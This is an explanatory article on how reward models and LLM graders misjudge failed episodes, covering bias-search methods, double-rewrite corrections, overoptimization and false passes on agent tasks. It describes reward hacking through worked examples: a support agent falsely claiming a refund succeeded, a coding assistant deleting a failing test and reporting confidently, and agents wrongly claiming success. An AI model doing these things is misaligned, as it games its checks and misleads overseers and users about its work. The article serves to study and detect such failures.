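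The synthetic failures showed that the grader accepted more wrong responses when it was given the correct answer. Normally, the grader extracts the answer from a response without seeing the correct one, and a program compares the two. When the researchers also gave it the correct answer, its accuracy on ordinary responses fell only from 95.0% to 94.6%, but its false-positive rate rose from 11.5% to 15.7% on responses with no final answer and from 18.0% to 22.4% on adversarial ones. This was probably because the grader sometimes copied the correct answer instead of finding the one in the response.

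### Searching for answers that the reward model misjudges

All of these methods require the investigator to know what failure to build. REFORM, from *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), uses the reward model's own scores to look for acceptable answers that score low and bad answers that score high.

To find bad answers with high scores, Pathmanathan and Huang start with a policy $\pi^-$ trained on reversed human preferences, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each position $i$ in the reply, this policy proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the search picks the one that maximises

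$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

Here $v$ is the candidate token, $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the search favors probable tokens. To find acceptable answers with low scores, the search uses a policy trained on the normal preferences and looks for low rewards instead. The reward model was trained on complete replies, so its scores for unfinished ones are only rough. The search therefore scores the finished reply again, and counts it as a failure only if an acceptable answer scores below the reply that people rejected, or a bad answer scores above the reply they preferred.

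In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The search found a refusal that scored −3.56, while a reply suggesting dirt and crushed vitamins, which might cause an allergic reaction, scored 0.73. If the refusal counts as the acceptable answer, the reward model scored the wrong reply higher by more than four points.

Two language models checked whether the answers the search found were still acceptable or bad, as intended. By their judgments, REFORM was better than random edits, or prompts that named a feature to change, at finding acceptable answers with low scores, and about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. Adding REFORM's examples to the reward model's training data made the reward model 35% to 45% more robust, on average, to other distortions such as padding and misspellings. This suggests that the search found more than a few isolated quirks.

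REFORM is good at finding weaknesses that nobody suspected, but it doesn't explain them. The refusal in the shampoo example also contains garbled words such as "rabbbiath", so its low score may have little to do with refusing. When the researchers let the search choose from ten or more tokens at each step, it found more bad answers with high scores, but the text became less readable.

### Proposing and testing biases automatically

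Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, search for descriptions of features instead of individual answers. Their method looks for features that a reward model favours and a capable language model, acting as a judge, dislikes. For a feature $A$, they measure the reward model's preference as the average score gap over pairs that differ in that feature:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{A=1}) - r(x, y_{A=0})\big]$$

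They also measure $J(A)$, the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the reply with the feature, with ties counting as half. The feature counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$. The search has five steps:

1. Generate prompts on 20 topics, such as requests for Python debugging help or questions about invented events. Collect replies from six language models of different sizes and score them with the reward model.
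2. Show a language model several replies to the same prompt with their scores, and ask which features separate the high-scoring replies from the low-scoring ones. Merge similar proposals to leave 64 candidates.
3. Have a second language model add each candidate feature to existing replies with as few changes as possible. Score the edited and original replies, and ask the judge to compare them.
4. Keep the candidates that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least, ask for four variations on each, and test again. Repeat this for five rounds in total.
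5. Test the survivors on new prompts with three editing models from different companies, and remove duplicates and harmless features by hand.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model then ranked first on RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark. The search produced 17 candidates on 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge, under a test that required the effect to appear with at least two of the three editing models.

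The reward model scored replies higher when they had triple spaces between words. One sampled reply contained a typo, so the search tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40 points. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91. Triple spacing raised it by 0.41 but won only 3% of the judge's comparisons. The preference for triple spacing appeared on most, but not all, topics that called for conversational text.

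A more worrying bias concerned invented facts. On questions about events that never happened, the search found that replies with made-up quotations from officials scored higher under the reward model. The researchers suspected a broader preference and wrote their own description, asking for specific false details that were not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points (±0.51), but the judge preferred the altered reply in only 15.6% of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point lead means a 93% chance that people would prefer the reply with the false details.

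Some biases depend on the topic. In a separate check of formatting, the reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. An investigator should therefore build edited pairs from prompts similar to those that produced the failure.

To find out what the search might miss, Wang and colleagues planted biases in the scores. They chose three features that a program can detect: an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists. They added a bonus to the score of every reply with the chosen feature, added random noise to all the scores, and checked whether the proposal step identified the feature. The step could still identify it when the bonus was small compared with the noise. Its success depended much more on how common the feature was, and it worked best when substantial shares of the replies had and lacked the feature. Each condition had only 10 trials,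 so the exact rates are uncertain.

This seriously limits investigations of rare failures, because the proposal step can only suggest features that occur in the sampled replies. Later rounds can sometimes find rarer features, as they did with triple spacing, which none of the original replies contained. If the investigator already knows what the failure looks like, it's better to write the description by hand and go straight to the edited pairs.

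### Testing an explanation in both directions

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to explain why two replies receive different scores. They trained a language model to propose explanations, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". An explanation passes only if adding the feature it describes to the lower-scoring reply raises that reply's score, and removing the feature from the higher-scoring reply lowers that reply's score.

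In one example, a user asks why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker reply raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of the stronger reply lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. Both scores changed as the explanation predicted.

Most explanations failed at least one of the two tests. On three reward models, between 38% and 48% of the trained system's explanations passed both, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model asked for explanations directly. So even a plausible explanation of why a failure scored well will probably fail when tested.

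Passing on a single pair is also fairly weak evidence, because the tests count any change in the right direction, however small. If an edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, and the two tests were independent, an irrelevant explanation would pass both 25% of the time. An investigator should test the explanation on many pairs and report the average size of the change.

He and colleagues also used the method to look for biases, keeping explanations that passed both tests on pairs where the reward model disagreed with people. For one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, these included padding, polished language and a more assertive tone. They then added the suspect features to replies that people had rejected, and trained the reward model to keep scoring those replies below the preferred ones. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7. However, training on the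 same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so the targeted pairs account for 2.5 points of the gain.

### When an edit changes more than one feature

The main objection to edited pairs is that a rewrite rarely changes only the intended feature. A language model asked to make a reply more honest may also fix its spelling, shorten it or make it more polite, and any of these changes can affect the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and biases towards the writing styles of particular language models. An edited reply can therefore gain or lose points just because of which model edited it.

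An example from He and colleagues shows the problem. A user asks why waves are always on land, and the proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to replies that ask which type of wave the user means. Adding such a question to the weaker reply raised its score by 2.47 points, but removing one from the stronger reply lowered its score by only 0.31. The added question had replaced an irrelevant sentence about water on the moon, so much of the increase may have come from deleting that sentence.

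More careful editing helps. He and colleagues had a language model first find the short phrases that show the feature, then told the editor to change as little else as possible. Two language models rated the quality of the edits on a 10-point scale, and with this method one model's average rating for removing a feature rose from 7.97 to 9.32. Some of the improvement may have come from a filter that discarded explanations that did not fit the pair.

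Another safeguard is to use several editing models, which can show which results depend on the editor. When Wang and colleagues had three editors add the exact phrase "Hope this helps!" to replies about Python, the average gains were 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88 points. When they asked the same editors to make replies include a claim of having searched for information, the gains were 2.68, 0.19 and 0.67. The second instruction leaves much more to the editor, so the three models in effect made different changes. Even when editors agree, they may all be making the same unrequested change, such as correcting typos.

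Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, introduced a correction for such habits, which is to rewrite the reply twice. The first rewrite removes the feature and the second puts it back. The investigator then compares the two rewrites with each other and leaves the original out, so that both members of the pair carry the editor's style. If $\text{Re}(y, 0)$ is a rewrite of reply $y$ without the feature and $\text{Re}(y, 1)$ is a rewrite with it, the two estimates for a reply that originally has the feature are

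$$\text{single rewrite: } r(y) - r(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

$$\text{double rewrite: } r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

This can make a large difference in the refund example. Suppose the reward model gives 0.7 points for the false claim that the refund went through. The editing model also tidies the grammar of everything it rewrites, and the reward model gives 0.9 points for the tidier grammar.

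| Version | False claim | Tidied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 1.8 |
| First rewrite | No | Yes | 2.0 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | Yes | 2.7 |

The single rewrite gives a gap of 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2, so the reward seems to penalise the lie slightly. The double rewrite gives the correct gap, 2.7 − 2.0 = +0.7, which means the reward favours the lie. An investigator who relied on the single rewrite would have looked for the fault in the policy's learning when it was in the reward.

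The error goes the other way if the investigator starts from an honest reply. Suppose the original scores 1.1. The editor adds the false claim but also tidies the text, which raises the score to 2.7, so the single rewrite gives a gap of +1.6. Rewriting that version to make it honest again gives a score of 2.0, so the double rewrite again gives a gap of +0.7.

This also explains why the two-way test in RewardExplainer is more reliable than either half alone. If a feature has no effect and the editor's tidying raises every score, the explanation will pass the adding test but fail the removing test, because removing the feature also raises the score. Explanations passed the adding test more often than the removing test in eight of the nine combinations of reward model and trained explainer that He and colleagues tested. Editors that improve whatever they rewrite would produce this pattern, but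 it could have other causes.

The definition from Wang and colleagues calls for rewriting both members of a pair, but to save money they used single rewrites in the automated bias search, with the original reply as the version without the feature. Their estimates may therefore include some effect of the editor's style. They did not report an easy check for triple spacing, which is to add the spaces with a find-and-replace command. Such a command changes nothing else, so a program is better than a language model whenever it can make the edit.

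Double rewriting gives the right average under two assumptions. The first is that the editor's unintended changes are the same, on average, in both directions. This would fail if the editor added an apology whenever it made a reply honest, but not when it made one dishonest. The second is that the unintended changes add the same number of points whether or not the feature is present. If good grammar added more points to a reply with good news, the correction would be incomplete. Reber and colleagues prove that these two assumptions are sufficient for the method to work.

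The investigator can also use the second rewrite to measure the editor's influence. That rewrite should have the same features as the original, so any difference between their scores comes from unintended changes. In the refund example, the difference is 2.7 − 1.8 = 0.9, which is larger than the effect under study. When Reber and colleagues rewrote a set of replies to change their sentiment and then changed it back, the distribution of scores did not return to the original.

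The choice of starting replies also matters, because the average effect of removing a feature from replies that have it can differ from the average effect of adding it to replies that don't. The effect of removing it is usually more relevant to diagnosing a failure, so the rewrites should start from real failures if there are any.

### Whether the policy would produce the episode

The other major objection is that the policy might never do what the synthetic episode shows. If a reward model gives extra points for triple spaces but the policy never writes them, those points have no effect on training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of some of the biases they found. They argue that such biases are still worth knowing about, because it's hard to predict what a policy will start to do during training.

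One check is to sample replies from the policy and count how many show the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues counted features in the original replies from their six models, no replies had triple spaces, but 14.8% of those about invented events already included a claim to have searched for information. A policy that behaved similarly would receive reward for such claims from the start of training. A behaviour that appears in none of 300 samples could still have a true rate as high as about 1%.

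For rarer behaviour, the investigator can calculate how probable the synthetic reply is under the policy. The policy doesn't have to generate anything for this. It processes the finished text, and the investigator records the probability it gave to each token. The usual summary is the average log-probability over the reply's $T$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

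In an agent's episode, the sum should include only the tokens the policy would have written, not tool outputs. The exact text of any long reply is extremely improbable, so the investigator has to compare the synthetic reply's average with the averages of the policy's own replies to similar prompts. If those range from −0.4 to −0.9 and the synthetic reply's average is −0.6, its wording is typical of the policy. If its average is −3, the policy probably wouldn't write that way, and a paraphrase in the policy's own style would make a better test.

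A message's average log-probability can hide how unlikely the misbehaviour is. Suppose a coding assistant's 200-token message averages −0.50 per token, and the investigator changes it so that one token begins a command to delete a file. If the policy gives that token a probability of 1 in 10,000, its log-probability is −9.2, but the average only falls to about −0.54. The investigator should therefore also check the probability of the token where the misbehaviour begins.

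A probability of 1 in 10,000 is high enough to matter in training. If the policy makes eight attempts at each of 50,000 tasks that offer the same opportunity, it will delete the file about 40 times, and a faulty reward could reinforce the deletion each time. As with sampled comparisons, the calculation should use a checkpoint saved during training. An outside auditor without access to token probabilities has to rely on sampling.

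Real failures provide the best check on synthetic ones, even if there are only a few. The investigator can score both and see whether the score gaps have the same sign and a similar size. Suppose 100 synthetic refund lies score 0.7 points above honest replies on average, but the four real ones in the logs score 0.3 points below. The synthetic lies probably contain something that the real ones lack. For example, a language model asked to write a lie may make it unusually detailed and confident, while the real agent only wrote "Done!"

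If people or a simple classifier can easily tell synthetic failures from real ones, the investigator can start by correcting the features they rely on, rebuilding the synthetic failures to match the real ones in length, tone and level of detail, and then score them again. If the gap still has the opposite sign from the gap for the real failures, the diagnosis should rest on the real ones.

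## Why reward models misjudge behaviour they were not trained on

A reward model scores any text it receives, and the score does not show whether the text is unlike the training data. The failures people investigate are often unusual, so investigators tend to need scores for the text on which the model is least reliable.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose the online shop's developers collected all their preference pairs from conversations in which the refund tool worked. In every pair, one reply said the refund went through, the other said it failed, and people preferred the first. At least two reward functions fit these choices equally well. Reward A gives 2 points to any reply that says the refund went through. Reward B gives 2 points to any reply that reports the tool's result correctly.

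| Refund tool | What the reply says | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | Refund went through | 2 | 2 |
| Worked | Refund failed | 0 | 0 |
| Failed | Refund went through | 2 | 0 |
| Failed | Refund failed | 0 | 2 |

On every training pair, rewards A and B both score the preferred reply 2 points higher, so they have the same loss, 0.13. But after a tool error, the false claim has a score gap of +2 under reward A and −2 under reward B. Even a million more pairs from conversations with a working tool would not help to choose between them. Which function the network ends up closer to depends on its starting weights, architecture and training details. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses "reward confusion" for errors that arise because limited preference data can't distinguish the true reward from incorrect alternatives.

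Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove how much this limits training in a simple model. Each possible response has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and people compare $M$ pairs of responses. For a response that appears in none of the pairs, the best available estimate is just the average. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing among the responses that people compared, of which there are at most $2M$. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

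$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}.$$

With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit only from about $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained much smaller reward models on its choices. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest model, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain achieved, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

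Real networks can do better than this model allows because similar responses tend to have similar quality, and a network can use that similarity to estimate how good an unfamiliar response is. But a poor estimate can be less accurate than the average.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model that misjudged unfamiliar behaviour in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the true reward was for staying in the inside room. The reward model learned from comparisons of episodes produced by a first policy, which was trained alongside it. This policy mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room. The researchers then froze the reward model and used it to train new policies from scratch. Some did much better than the first policy, but almost as many did much worse and received almost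 no true reward. The reward model wrongly assigned high rewards to parts of the outside room, where the comparisons had barely constrained it, and the first policy's good behaviour had not revealed these errors.

In a second experiment, with a simulated running robot, the researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed but gave the first policy up to eight times as much training. The first policy ran better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model ran worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled first policy supplies too few examples of poor or middling running, so the reward model guides an untrained policy badly. The longer training made no significant difference in the two-room world. In both experiments, the "human" preferences came from a formula. If this explanation is right, a reward model trained mostly on comparisons between competent episodes may re-score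 failures poorly, because it has learned little about incompetent behaviour.

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) examined how reward models treat unfamiliar text. Ten open-source reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including code fragments, emoji and pieces of words.

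The rankings agreed to some extent but differed substantially. One model ranked forms of "love" and "wonder" near the top and violent words and slurs at the bottom, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" first and mostly code fragments at the bottom. If an outside auditor can't get the original reward model and uses a public one with similar benchmark results, the two may score ordinary replies similarly but could easily score a strange failure differently.

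Some of the differences between rankings came from the language models that the reward models were built from. More common words also scored higher in all ten reward models when the question asked for the "best" thing, and in seven when it asked for the "worst". After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in two models for "best" and eight for "worst". How common a word is has no bearing on whether it is a good answer, so the preference may be left over from the original language model.

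A reward model's design also affects how well it generalises. Implicit reward models derive their scores from a language model's own probabilities for the text. Razin et al. (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that these models relied more on superficial wording than reward models with a dedicated output for the score, and often generalised worse when the wording changed.

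### Features that used to accompany quality

In the refund example, Reward A relies on good news, a feature that accompanied quality throughout the training data. The false claim still earns the 2 points because it contains good news, even though it lacks the truth that made good news valuable. Many of the errors researchers have found in real reward models have this form.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, tested which features a reward model falls back on when a pair is new to it. They used two sets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs, and trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of each. Every pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 versions and absent for the other five. For each pair they calculated

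$$\text{memorization} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair in training}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pair held out}).$$

If versions of the reward model trained on a pair give the preferred reply a 90% chance of winning, and versions trained without that pair give it 40%, the memorization is 0.5. The reward model has learned the answer for that pair without learning a rule that would have produced it.

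On held-out pairs, the reward models relied on length and compliance. They tended to be right when people had preferred the longer reply or the one that did what the user asked. When people had preferred a brief reply or a refusal, the models often had to memorize the answer. So when an agent carries out a request it should have refused, a reward model may score compliance above refusal in that new case, even if it scores the refusals in its training data correctly.

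The models also memorized facts about how the datasets were made. In one dataset, 21 language models wrote the replies, and the strongest predictor of how the reward models performed was which of them had written each reply. In the other, performance on held-out pairs dropped for one group of users, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Neither fact has much to do with what people want in general. The main experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The analysis finds associations between features and errors, so it can't prove that a feature caused an error.

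Larger, better reward models have similar problems. The five that Fein and colleagues tested included the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. In one test, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When both answers are wrong, a good reward model should favour the hedged one, but all five favoured the confident one. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. A coding assistant that confidently reports a repair it never made may therefore outscore one that made the repair and admits some doubt.

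Another test used only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest. When the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user, the answer that agreed with the user scored highest between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the reward model. The two worst models were an older one, at 63%, and a newer one, at 58%.

Writing style also affected the scores. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each reply was of each of ten language models, and compared this with the reply's score. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 would mean that style accounts for roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks replies.

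Christian and colleagues found that one reward model scored "homosexuals" at −11.31 as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, almost as low as the worst-scoring code fragment, while "freedom" got 3.36. They suggest that words for minority groups appeared disproportionately in the unsafe replies that people rejected, so the model learned to penalise the words themselves. An episode could therefore lose points just for mentioning such a group.

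### Why training finds the overestimates

Even if a reward model's errors are random, they don't average out when a process such as reinforcement learning selects episodes for their high scores.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse the simplest case. The score $S$ is the true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$, where $Q$ and $E$ are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero. Among episodes with a score of $s$, the average error is then

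$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid S=s] = \big(s - \mathbb{E}[S]\big)\,\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

When a score exceeds the average, the part of the excess due to error equals the excess multiplied by the error's share of the total variance. The rest is real quality.

Selecting the best of 16 samples shows how much this matters. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, the score's standard deviation is $\sqrt{1+1} = 1.41$. The best of 16 therefore scores about 2.5 on average, and half of that is error. If the error's standard deviation is 3, the winner scores much higher but is worse:

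| | Error deviation 1 | Error deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the score | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Average score of the best of 16 | 2.50 | 5.58 |
| Part that is true quality | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Part that is error | 1.25 | 5.03 |
| Error's share | 50% | 90% |

A perfect scorer would have found a reply with a quality of 1.77. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this effect is more commonly called the optimizer's curse and is related to regression to the mean. It also happens with people. Someone who gets the top mark among 16 candidates in a noisy exam was probably a bit lucky.

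The calculation also shows why training moves towards unfamiliar behaviour. Suppose eight of the 16 replies resemble the reward model's training data and are scored with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, while the other eight are off-distribution and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. All 16 come from the same range of true quality. An off-distribution reply will get the highest score about 89% of the time. A policy trained on such scores learns to produce more of the behaviour that the reward model judges least accurately, because that behaviour gets the largest overestimates.

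Gao and colleagues measured the effect of this selection. To avoid paying people for many judgements, they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ replies, and scored the results with the gold model.

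At first both scores rose. Then the gold score began to fall while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the replies from the starting policy (it is the square root of a standard distance between probability distributions, the KL divergence). With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, and is back to zero when $d$ is 5. The researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully at $n = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores held up longer.

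The gold model was a neural network with the same kind of architecture as the others. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, so their experiments include only some of the errors that would occur in real training.

LLM graders can produce the same pattern without being trained on preference pairs for the task. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer against a list of criteria, and they used the score as the reward. Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions and graded each answer with both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs about 20 times as much to run.

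The policy's score from the stronger grader peaked at 31.2% of the weighted criteria around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training grader kept rising, to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In a parallel experiment on scientific questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Late in training, the policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to the scientific questions reached the length limit.

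Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores aren't ground truth either, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But if Sonnet were merely stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would have risen along with those of the training grader, GPT-4o-mini. At step 600, almost all the disagreements between the two were over criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Sonnet rejected. GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that Sonnet accepted. Selection for overestimates would produce this imbalance, although some of it must come from GPT-4o-mini's general leniency, because the gap was already large before the scores diverged.

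Yang and colleagues found that randomly leaving out some of the criteria at each step reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Fixing one known bias at a time may be less effective. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that when developers remove a reward model's preference for a feature such as length, training can push the policy towards a related one, such as style. Audits can miss this shift because they test the reward model on a different range of texts from those the policy later produces.

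### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula predicts that more selection always brings at least a little more true quality, so it can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall. They attribute most of the fall to the reward model's failures outside its training distribution. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores past the point where extra length stops helping.

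In the formula's terms, quality and error are then no longer independent. When the two are correlated, the error's share of a high score becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_E^2 + c}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2 + 2c},$$

where $c$ is their covariance, which is negative if the model tends to overestimate poor replies. With a quality deviation of 1, an error deviation of 3 and a correlation of −0.5, $c$ is −1.5 and the share is 7.5/7, or 107%. An error share above 100% means that higher scores go with lower quality, so selecting for the score makes replies worse from the start. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works through the normal case without assuming independence. It finds that when quality varies more than error does, a positive covariance also increases the error's share.

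Picking the highest-scoring replies can fail to find very good ones even when the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), quality has a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad replies exactly right, but for ordinary replies, with a quality between −1 and 1, its errors have a standard deviation of 2. Almost every reply that scores above 8 is then an ordinary one with a large positive error, so its quality is at most 1, however high the score. If errors of the same size had affected all replies equally, a reply scoring 8 would have had an expected quality of 1.6, and expected quality would have kept rising with the score.

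The formula applies to episodes picked for their high scores, so it can also fail when an episode was picked for another reason. Most investigations start with a complaint, which means people picked the episode because it was bad. Suppose they judge its quality to be −2 and it scored +1, making the error 3. With equal standard deviations of 1, the formula would have estimated the error at only 0.5, because it doesn't take into account that the reply is known to be bad.

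Failures from a trained policy have usually been selected twice. Training made high-scoring behaviour more common, and people then reported the bad examples. The reward model overestimated any behaviour that is both highly rewarded and plainly bad, so investigators should expect large errors in such a collection even if the reward model is accurate on most replies. If people had collected failures based on quality alone, the errors would average zero in the independent model, and a hundred replies with a quality of −2 would have an average score of −2.

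### Low scores can be wrong too

Overestimates are so common in a trained policy's output because training selects for behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores some behaviour too high and some too low, and some of these errors come from attempts to correct earlier ones.

Fein and colleagues showed this with school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. An older reward model was no better than chance at telling the two short answers apart, but usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one, presumably because it was longer. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, made the opposite mistake. They were good at scoring the short correct answer above the wrong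 one but did so less often with the padded answer, so a wrong answer could win just by being shorter.

Even a helpful hint could lower a correct answer's score. Without a hint, the older reward model favoured the correct answer on every question in one test by Fein and colleagues. When the user suggested that answer, the model favoured it only 60% of the time.

A low score for a failure is therefore weak evidence that the reward discourages the misbehaviour. Take the coding assistant that deletes a test it could not pass, and suppose that a reward model scores its final message:

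| Episode | Final message | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Proper repair | Short and confident | 1.5 |
| Deleted test, as logged | Long and hesitant | 0.4 |
| Deleted test, reworded | Short and confident | 1.9 |

The logged failure has a score gap of −1.1 because its message is long and hesitant, so the negative gap doesn't rule out the reward as a cause. When the same deletion comes with a confident message, the gap is +0.4, and a policy that produced both versions during training would have learned to delete the test and write a confident message. Scoring edited versions of the failure can show whether the low score depends on the misbehaviour.

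The reward model can also misjudge the acceptable episode. Good behaviour in a difficult situation often means refusing, admitting uncertainty or contradicting the user, and reward models tend to score all three too low. If the proper repair in the table had come with a hesitant message and scored 0.2, the logged failure would have had a positive gap despite its own low score.

### Scores that training never computed

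As with the bonus for triple spaces, a wrong score affects a policy only if it was computed during training, which limits what a re-score can explain. Suppose the support agent first makes a false refund claim after a change to the shop's software, in a kind of conversation that never came up in training, and the reward model gives the claim a high score. That score reveals a weakness the agent might learn to exploit in further training, but it can't explain why the agent made the claim. The behaviour must come from what the agent learned in other episodes, perhaps from being rewarded for cheerful replies when the refund tool worked. The investigator can check by searching the training logs for the closest episodes and looking at the rewards they received.

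Behaviour can also be missing from the reward model's training data but common in the policy's. Reinforcement learning often causes this, because it moves the policy towards replies that nobody had written when people made the comparisons. The reward model's scores may measure the quality of such replies very badly, but they can still explain the policy's behaviour because they were the rewards it received.

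## How reward models score failed agent and robot episodes

Many of the reward model tests described so far used single replies, but an investigator often has to score a whole episode with dozens of commands, screenshots or video frames. Several studies published in 2026 gave failed episodes of this kind to reward models and LLM graders. A recurring error was the *false pass*, in which the scorer treats a failed episode as a success.

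### How often graders pass failed computer tasks

For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 episodes in which AI agents used websites, phones, and Windows and Linux computers. The tasks took up to 100 steps. The agents failed in 579 episodes, and none of these failures was synthetic. Three people independently judged each episode. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers agreed on a verdict or discarded the episode.

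The researchers then tested 27 general-purpose models as LLM graders. Each grader received the task, the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots, and had to answer "success" or "fail". The prompt warned that the agent's history might wrongly claim success. The researchers also picked out 284 hard episodes, mostly ones on which the human judges had disagreed. The table gives the share of episodes that some of the graders passed:

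| Grader | All failures | All successes | Hard failures | Hard successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 91.1% | 30.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.8% | 73.0% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 96.8% | 82.8% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.1% | 98.9% | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning) | 14.0% | 86.6% | 42.4% | 66.3% |

Together, the 27 graders passed three failed episodes for every successful one they rejected. The collection has only 1.3 failures for every success, so its composition explains little of the imbalance. For the strongest graders, the ratio was about two to one. Those models date from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better.

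A low false-pass rate can also mislead. GPT-5.2 passed fewer failures than Claude Opus 4.8, but it rejected 27% of successes. On hard episodes it passed 30% of successes and 23% of failures, so its verdicts barely separated the two. A 0 from GPT-5.2 on a hard episode is therefore little evidence, on its own, that the episode failed.

OS-Shepherd-9B is a small open model that Sun and colleagues trained to grade less leniently. They first fine-tuned it on about 97,000 labelled examples, keeping only episodes on which several strong graders agreed. They then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 more, mostly false successes that the model misjudged at first but sometimes got right on repeated tries.

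After this training, the model passed 42.4% of the hard failures, down from 85.9%. But it also passed only 66.3% of the hard successes, down from 97.7%, so much of the change came from rejecting more episodes overall. The gap between the two pass rates grew from 12 points to 24, which is a real improvement but smaller than the drop in passed failures. A model with about four times as many parameters still passed 39.9% of the hard failures after the same training.

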